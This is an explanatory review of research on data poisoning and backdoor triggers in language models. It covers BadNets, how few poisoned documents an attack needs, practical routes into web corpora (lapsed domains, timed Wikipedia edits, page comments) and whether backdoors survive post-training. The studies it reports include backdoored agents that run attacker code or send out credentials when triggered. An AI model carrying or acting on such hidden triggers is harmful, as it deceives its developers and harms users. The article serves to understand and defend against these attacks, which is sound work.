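# Data poisoning and backdoor triggers in large language models

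## What is a backdoor in a trained model, and how does poisoned data create one?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The trigger can be a word, a string of characters, a topic or a situation. Without it the model behaves normally, so its developer has no obvious reason to suspect anything. Researchers first demonstrated such backdoors in image classifiers in 2017. They have since studied them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which learn from more text than anyone could read.

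Some poisoning changes a model's behavior without planting a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the training data were enough to slant a model, even on subjects those answers didn't cover. The slant doesn't depend on a secret phrase, so a developer who asks the model about politics has a fair chance of noticing it. A backdoor is harder to find because the developer would have to use the trigger by chance.

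### Where the training data come from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the training text more probable. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text taken mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or an agent. Developers fine-tune it on example requests and answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

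Anyone who can put text on the web is a possible supplier of pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied the practicality of this less. Developers also reuse public datasets, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts more than 100,000 of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, lists published attacks on pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and the human feedback behind preference training.

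A backdoor is in the model's weights, so every copy of the model has it. In prompt injection, a different attack, the attacker hides instructions in something a finished model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The weights do not change, and removing the text removes the problem. In slides for NIST, the US standards agency, Vassilev classifies poisoning as a training-time attack and manipulation of a running model as an inference-time attack. NIST's taxonomy, as the OECD summarises it, also lists poisoning and prompt injection separately.

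In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) use "backdoor" more broadly, to include some attacks that work purely through the prompt. An attacker with access to the weights may also write a backdoor directly into them, without any poisoned data.

### What training does with a poisoned example

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives an example in which small open models learn to answer questions about capital cities. Users in the training prompts often suggest an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the models learn to give the right capital regardless. In the poisoned examples, a short phrase precedes the question, and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the models agreed with the wrong suggestion on practically every prompt that contained the phrase. On prompts without it, they still got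 about 88% right, the same as before.

The training objective explains why both things happen at once. Call the ordinary pairs of prompt $x$ and answer $y$ the clean set. The attacker's pairs, in which the prompt contains the trigger $t$ and the answer is a target $y^*$ of the attacker's choosing, form the poisoned set. Training on the two together looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this sum as small as possible:

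$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}}\ell(x,y;\theta)\;+\sum_{(x,y^*)\in D_{\text{poison}}}\ell(x\oplus t,\,y^*;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $x\oplus t$ is the prompt with the trigger inserted, and $\ell$ is the loss, the usual measure of how badly the model predicts an answer, here one made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{1}{P_\theta(a_i \text{ given } x, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})}$$

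Each token of the answer adds to the loss, and it adds more when the model gave it a lower probability given the text before it. A token assigned a probability of one half adds about 0.7, and one assigned a probability of one in a thousand adds about 6.9. Before the model has learned the backdoor, it assigns the attacker's answer a low probability, so the loss on that answer is high and training adjusts the model strongly to reduce it.

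The developer sees one dataset and one loss, not separate sums over the clean and poisoned examples, and only the attacker knows which examples are poisoned.

Makhlouf and colleagues reason that because the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, the model can learn a shortcut from the trigger to the target and ignore the rest of the prompt. The clean examples continue to reinforce the normal answer when the trigger is absent. The model can therefore keep the loss low on both poisoned and clean examples with little conflict, since the two sets contain different inputs.

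To undo the association, the training data would need examples that contain the trigger and give the normal answer, and ordinary data contain very few. When Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models further on clean data, the planted behaviour still appeared in 99% of triggered tests on average. Khilar also cites theoretical work in which the attack's unavoidable harm to performance on clean inputs grows with how often clean data contain the trigger, which makes everyday words poor triggers. Souly and colleagues, however, found that long stretches of clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor.

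An attacker who runs the training can also strengthen the backdoor directly by giving its loss more weight. The objective in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes a factor $\lambda$ that sets this weight. An attacker who can only poison the data has to add or change examples to give the backdoor more weight.

A backdoor doesn't require a special mechanism inside the model. Models often learn false shortcuts from clean data. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker can sometimes exploit them just like planted ones. A poisoner adds a false pattern to the data on purpose, and the model learns it through ordinary training.

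Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because the test questions do not contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token phrases.

### BadNets

The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Training an image network could then take weeks on many processors, so users often outsourced it. *BadNets* describes a user who sends a trainer the network's design and the training data, and gets back the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer, and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on held-out images. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a network that passes this test but fails on inputs the trainer chooses. Because the design is fixed, the same weights must both perform the intended task and detect the trigger.

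Gu and colleagues demonstrated a backdoor in a standard classifier of handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every original image. In one version, the attacker trained the network to read each triggered digit as the next digit up. The network did so on more than 99% of triggered images, while its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. Some of the filters in its first layer detected the trigger. The lowest share of poisoned training images that Gu and colleagues mention as sufficient is 10%, which is high by later standards.

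Gu and colleagues then attacked networks that classify American street signs, using a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Three backdoored networks, each with a different sticker design, classified between 90% and 94% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for the network trained without poisoned data, so only one of the three was noticeably less accurate. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

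The best-known figure in the paper needs some care. The abstract reports that the backdoor can persist when a user retrains the network for another task, and causes an average drop in accuracy of 25%. The task was recognising Swedish signs, and these are the results behind the claim:

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
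| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

Poisoning alone left the retrained network 8.6 points less accurate than the clean one on stickered signs. The gap reaches 25 points only in the last row, where the attacker also multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the sticker. That step reduced accuracy on clean signs as well. The backdoor survived retraining, but this was a weak test because retraining replaced only the final, fully connected layers. The earlier layers, including the neurons that detect the sticker, stayed as the attacker had left them.

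Besides outsourcing, Gu and colleagues worried about users downloading ready-made networks. At the most popular repository of the time, 22 entries had no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify that a file is the original. One widely used model did not match its checksum, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch.

### What changes with language models

The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* controls the data, the training settings, and the finished weights. Someone who poisons a language model through its data has much less power, because they only contribute some text, which the developer trains on without knowing it is there. Souly and colleagues still managed to plant backdoors this way in models of up to 13 billion parameters, with as few as 250 poisoned documents.

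Language also allows subtler triggers than a sticker. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes the triggered prompt as $g(x,t)$, where $g$ is the operation that applies the trigger $t$ to the prompt $x$. The simplest operation inserts a fixed phrase. Fendley and colleagues also found attacks that rewrite a sentence in a particular grammatical form or literary style, and others whose trigger is a concept, such as the mention of a certain profession. The poisoned examples in these attacks share no single string, so a search for suspicious strings will find little. Reese and colleagues describe models triggered by dates, which behave well when the prompt gives one year and insert security flaws into code when it gives the next.

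The type of trigger affects who sets the backdoor off. A secret phrase is useful only to someone who can get it into the input, but ordinary users will bring up a topic or a date on their own.

An attacker can also use poisoned examples whose labels a human checker would agree with, which is called a clean-label attack. Fendley and colleagues describe one in which the attacker links a particular name to positive sentiment using only texts that really are positive.

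Attackers can also plant a wider range of behaviours in a language model than in an image classifier, which can only give a wrong label. A backdoored language model can write gibberish, switch languages, push an opinion or answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. In an agent, the planted behaviour can be an action, such as running unauthorised code.

### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of tests without the trigger in which the model behaves as it should. Souly and colleagues add near-trigger accuracy, the share of tests with a similar-looking but different phrase in which the model also behaves as it should. One of their backdoors made a model switch from English to German. Here are invented results for two models with a backdoor of that sort, as the number of replies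 in German out of 100 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 96 | 97 |
| With a phrase that resembles it | 3 | 58 |
| With neither | 1 | 1 |

Models A and B have similar attack success rates (96% and 97%) and the same clean accuracy (99%), but near-trigger accuracy is 97% for Model A and only 42% for Model B. Model B's backdoor also responds to many phrases similar to the trigger, so someone is far more likely to set it off by accident and investigate.

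Clean accuracy means different things in different papers. Khilar uses it for the share of capitals the model gets right. Makhlouf and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, use it for the share of harmful requests the model refuses when the trigger is absent. Across four models, they report attack success of 86% to 95% and clean accuracy of 79% to 99%. The backdoor is poorly hidden at the low end of that clean accuracy range, because the model fails to refuse about one harmful request in five even without the trigger.

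Souly and colleagues measure gibberish by degree, using the rise in perplexity (a score for how improbable a text is) from replies without the trigger to replies with it. For behaviours that are scored as present or absent, the result depends on how many answers are sampled, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Pass@32 counts a test prompt as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers shows the behaviour, so it can be much higher than a rate based on single answers.

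Fendley and colleagues define the poisoning rate as the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned. For pretraining, the share of tokens is usually more informative, because documents vary enormously in length.

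## Can an outsider poison web training data, and how many documents does it take?

To plant a backdoor during pretraining, an outsider has to get text into the corpus, and enough of it for the model to learn the behaviour. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and their results are hard to combine.

In hundreds of papers, researchers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the consequences. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker with no inside knowledge of the developer could actually do it. They found one method that works on datasets published as lists of web addresses and another for periodic snapshots of a site.

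### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

The makers of large image datasets often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Developers then download the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the makers looked at them. Whoever controls a site in the meantime can replace its images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the makers and the developer get different files from the same address.

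An attacker can gain control of some training data cheaply by buying lapsed domain names, which anyone can do once a site's owner stops paying. Carlini and colleagues checked ten popular datasets and found images on lapsed domains in all of them, from 0.29% of LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, to 6.48% of PubFig, released in 2010. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because some domains had lapsed during the nearly year-long collection.

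In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, but Carlini and colleagues caused targeted errors with far fewer. For each of ten target labels, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy and trained an image-and-text model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model gave a particular picture the wrong label they had chosen. The attack affected single pictures and used no trigger, so the result doesn't carry over directly to backdoors in language models.

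They also bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. A search of two of the datasets found no sign that anyone had done so.

The proposed fix is for the dataset's makers to publish a cryptographic hash of every file, so that the download tool can discard any file that doesn't match. This stops the attack, but it also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and re-encode their images. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes.

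Six of the datasets have since published hashes, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent. Carlini and colleagues agreed, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked these checks.

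### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Text corpora more often start from an existing snapshot, and everyone who downloads it gets the same text. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of itself twice a month and forbids developers to crawl the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot process goes through the articles in a predictable order, which makes an attack called frontrunning possible. The attacker estimates when the process will reach an article and edits it shortly before. Even if an editor soon undoes the change, the snapshot keeps it.

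Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia's public edit history and did not edit any articles. They could estimate when an article would be saved in a snapshot to within about an hour, and about 32% of the corrections in the history had taken longer than that. Allowing for malicious edits that would miss the snapshot or be corrected before it, they conservatively estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. In the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

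Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could edit all of Wikipedia in a day without hitting rate limits and bans. The 6.5% figure is more useful as the average chance that a single well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues propose two fixes. Wikipedia could process its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a random order would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from a malicious edit timed for the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Of the bad edits that editors eventually revert, they revert about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither fix works against an edit too subtle for editors to notice. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem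 before publication, but Carlini and colleagues don't report any change to the snapshots.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind the OLMo 3 models, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked for a way into ordinary pages, and settled on public comments. They estimated how often a comment would get through each stage between a web page and a finished corpus:

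| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page survives filtering | 5.5% | 0.13% |

The first figure comes from a sample of 181,857 pages in a late-2025 crawl. For the other two, Graf and colleagues took saved copies of pages, replaced real comments with short questions and answers of their own, and ran the copies through Dolma 3's three filters. Simple rules on things like length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, for an overall rate of 5.5%. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, so most of the losses were not due to the poison. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments repeatedly using feedback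 from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

The estimate is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about one page in 750. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments, so it describes the share of pages open to attack rather than what a real campaign would achieve.

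The 0.13% figure understates an attacker's chance of success per attempt because it counts pages without comments as failed attempts. Among pages with comments, the chance is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. But both figures are too high in another respect, because many pages with comments won't accept one from a stranger. In a separate count of about 373,000 such pages, only 23% had a form that anyone could use without an account. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. It also relies on one set of training-data filters, and commercial developers may use others.

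Buying advertisements doesn't work, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser has run the scripts that fetch the ads. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots in its pages and found that 93% were empty and none held a text ad. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the ads appeared, but 76% of the slots held a sealed frame from another site, which text extraction can't read. About 6% contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. Sponsored articles might get through, but a site's owner has to approve them, so Graf and colleagues left them out.

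### How many documents a model needs

Before 2025, researchers studying pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned text for a larger model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

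The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

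The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it directly in a pretrained model. Other backdoors, such as one that unlocks harmful answers, can be measured only after fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse.

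The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful if the trigger raises the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise was above 200 by the end of training. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published training curves showing that with 250 documents the smallest model ended with the weakest backdoor, a rise of about 240, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models reached 400 to 500. In most runs the backdoor appeared once the model had seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had also seen.

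The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the poisoning rate was tiny:

$$250\times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data, about 20 times their share of the largest model's data. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's data would have to supply about 155,000 documents of this length.

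Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution because they learn from fewer examples. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, which probably also helps the attack. The poisoned share does matter for cruder damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's predictions of clean text get worse as the share rises.

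### Other behaviours and other stages of training

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so for further tests Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway version its developers had released. They planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the rate. The attack was less efficient when many poisoned examples were packed into the same batch, the group of examples used for a single update of the weights. Souly and colleagues think the model may need a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

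The number of poisoned examples needed was not 250 in every setting. One test used batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, starting from three different points in Pythia's training. The attack became strong after four batches each time, or about 4,100 examples, whether the model had seen a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it.

How fast the backdoor weakened under further clean training depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they couldn't explain the pattern from three cases. In another run, clean training also made the backdoor more precise. The model soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but its response to the real one faded only gradually, so clean training can make a backdoor harder to notice for a while.

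Fine-tuning gave the same picture. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The extra clean data made almost no difference. They fitted this formula to the results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $\beta$ for the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

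By this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000.

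The order of the data mattered more than the amount. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also mattered. When Souly and colleagues lowered it for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

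The main result is therefore about backdoors that produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters, measured before any post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a pretraining backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a small imitation of it, they fine-tuned a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. This test was easy for the defender because the examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know what that behaviour was.

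### Would 250 comments be enough?

Graf and colleagues combine the two results. If 250 documents are enough and 0.13% of attempts get into the corpus, an attacker has to target about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). They give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider achievable with automated commenting.

This treats a comment as equal to one of Souly and colleagues' documents, but the comments are much shorter. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, which is 3% of the 420,000 in the original experiment. Matching the full amount would take 8,400 comments in the finished corpus and more than six million attempted pages. Nobody knows whether the number of tokens is what matters, though. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so a short burst of gibberish might work almost as well as a long one, or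 hardly at all.

The content also differs. The 0.13% figure applies to fluent English questions and answers. A page with a long run of random tokens would probably do worse, since some of the filters look for that sort of text. Fluent comments could carry a different backdoor, but we can't infer from Souly and colleagues' 250 documents how many it would take. Graf and colleagues did train models on comment-style poison, but it had no trigger and was meant to make the models favour one company over another.

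An attacker who controls a whole page can include more poisoned text. Anthropic argues that the number of documents was never the main obstacle, because anyone who could guarantee that one poisoned page enters the corpus could simply make the page longer. The Pythia results cast some doubt on this, since concentrated poison worked less well there. But an attacker with a lapsed domain or a personal website could at least publish documents as long as the ones Souly and colleagues used.

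Backdoors that are more useful to an attacker may also need far more poisoned documents than those that produce gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's code, but 250 documents had no effect at any of the three model sizes they tested.

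## Does a planted backdoor survive later training?

A chatbot or agent goes through several rounds of post-training before anyone uses it, so a backdoor planted in web data is useful to an attacker only if it survives all of them. The street-sign backdoor in *BadNets* survived retraining that changed only the network's last layers, but post-training a language model can change every weight.

The best-known experiment on the question is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to Hu and colleagues' summary, the researchers deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into language models, and the backdoors survived clean safety training. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result doesn't show that models become deceptive unprompted. It also doesn't show that poisoned web pages would have the same effect, since the researchers chose the fine-tuning data themselves.

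Later in 2024, Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and found effects that lasted through fine-tuning and preference training. They looked only at what a chatbot writes, so it remained unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could still control an agent's actions after a developer had trained it to use tools.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues tested whether a planted backdoor survives later training by training agents from scratch. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. The later training was all clean, and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks. The finished agent turns a user's request into a command for the computer to run. The planted behaviour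 was to produce a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger, a rare string and any file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could appear without the attacker's help when someone used the agent on that company's machines. The test prompts used paths absent from the poisoned documents.

These are the results after all the clean training, averaged over three runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

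| Model | Natural trigger, Pass@32 | Natural trigger, single answers | Rare trigger, Pass@32 | Rare trigger, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues mainly report Pass@32, on the grounds that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. If the agent has only a 1% chance of producing the command on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is

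$$1-(1-0.01)^{32}\approx 27.5\%$$

The chance that the agent produced the command varied a lot from prompt to prompt. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent produced it in 3.96% of its answers to prompts with the rare trigger. If the chance had been the same for every prompt, Pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries, would have been about 73%. It was only 20%, and on those prompts the agent produced the command roughly one time in five.

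Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to trigger instead of removing it. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, average Pass@32 was 30.2% right after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. It rose to 92.0% after fine-tuning and barely changed during preference training and reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format used for requests. Even a developer who knew the trigger could therefore test the pretrained model and miss the backdoor.

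The form of the poison mattered a great deal. The figures in the table are for documents that described the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With sample conversations instead, Pass@32 for the largest model was 3.2% with the natural trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training easily overwrites a model's habit of responding in a certain way, but not what it has learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly.

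The gap between the two triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because some of it may come from differences in the tasks. Prompts with the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up on a machine, and running a downloaded script is a normal way to do that. For the rare trigger, the researchers used unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything.

Agents trained without poison never produced the command on any prompt, and the poisoned agents never produced it on a standard set of 300 command-line requests. But the controls did not include the setup requests with another company's path, so we can't tell how much the natural trigger depends on the name. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the command appeared in the agent's answer, and did not test a real break-in. A language model that checked a sample of these commands judged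 that nearly all would have worked.

### Smaller amounts of poison

The attack became much weaker with less poison. Hu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, using one run at each rate. Pass@32 fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4% (14 of the 1,000 test prompts), a slight rise that they attribute to noise. Only 0.07% of individual answers at that poisoning rate contained the command, but the agent never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor had survived.

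At a rate of 0.0005%, Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contain 500,000 tokens, or about 200 each, while those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680. So the 2,500 documents contain about as much poisoned text as the 250 that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues found no effect with 250 documents, but these contained only about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the other study. The two results therefore conflict less than the document counts suggest, although the agent backdoor was still far weaker for a similar amount of text.

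### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Attack success rose with model size in the main experiment, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning.

They pretrained five models, of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included their comment-style poison, which had no trigger and favoured one company over a rival. To measure the effect, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two statements that were identical except that the companies' names were swapped. The score is how often the model preferred the statement that favoured the attacker's company. This table shows how many percentage points higher the score was than for an unpoisoned model of the same size, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%:

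| Model | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poisoned text behind these figures labeled each speaker, as in a chat transcript. Without labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared (−0.3 points). Each score comes from only 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the last two rows may not differ from zero or from each other.

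The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | One specific command after a trigger | A general preference, with no trigger |
| Measure | Whether the command appears in sampled answers | Which of two statements is more probable |
| Model sizes | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Pretraining data | 100 billion tokens at every size | 40 tokens per parameter |
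| Clean training afterwards | Fine-tuning, preferences, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning only |

The disagreement comes partly from the different ranges of model size the two groups tested. Where the ranges overlap, both groups found little of the backdoor left after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter agent, for example, produced the command in 0.7% of single answers. Their strong backdoor appeared at 4 billion parameters, which is larger than any model Graf and colleagues trained. Pass@32 does not explain the disagreement, because attack success in Hu and colleagues' experiment also rose with size when they counted single answers.

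The amount of training data makes both trends harder to interpret. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text, so their largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens and their smallest on only 2.6 million. The largest model kept less of the effect despite training on 20 times as many poisoned tokens. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same text, which came to about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so their main experiment can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of tokens per parameter.

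In some of the smaller runs, where the amount of text did grow with the model, final Pass@32 did not rise steadily with model size. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, it was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These are single runs, and the poisoning rate fell as the models grew, so they don't establish a downward trend either.

The trigger is probably the most important difference. Clean fine-tuning data rarely contain the trigger, which protects a backdoor. A general preference lacks this protection because any training that changes how the model answers ordinary questions can also change the preference. Both results can therefore be right because they concern different kinds of poison. Neither is much evidence about models hundreds of times larger, and the prediction that those models will be more vulnerable is based on three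 model sizes.

### Backdoors in models that developers adapt

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained. An attacker who supplies that model has the same power as the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*, and can check that the backdoor works before release. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied this situation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), using open coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made a software-engineering agent send private login credentials to the attacker. At release, it worked in all 100 triggered tests for each model. The researchers then trained the models on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would.

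They also tested a version in which the attacker prepares the backdoor further before release so that it will last longer. Attack success after each stage of clean training was as follows:

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
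| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, but further fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data did not eliminate it. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect, since a difference of one percentage point here represents a single test.

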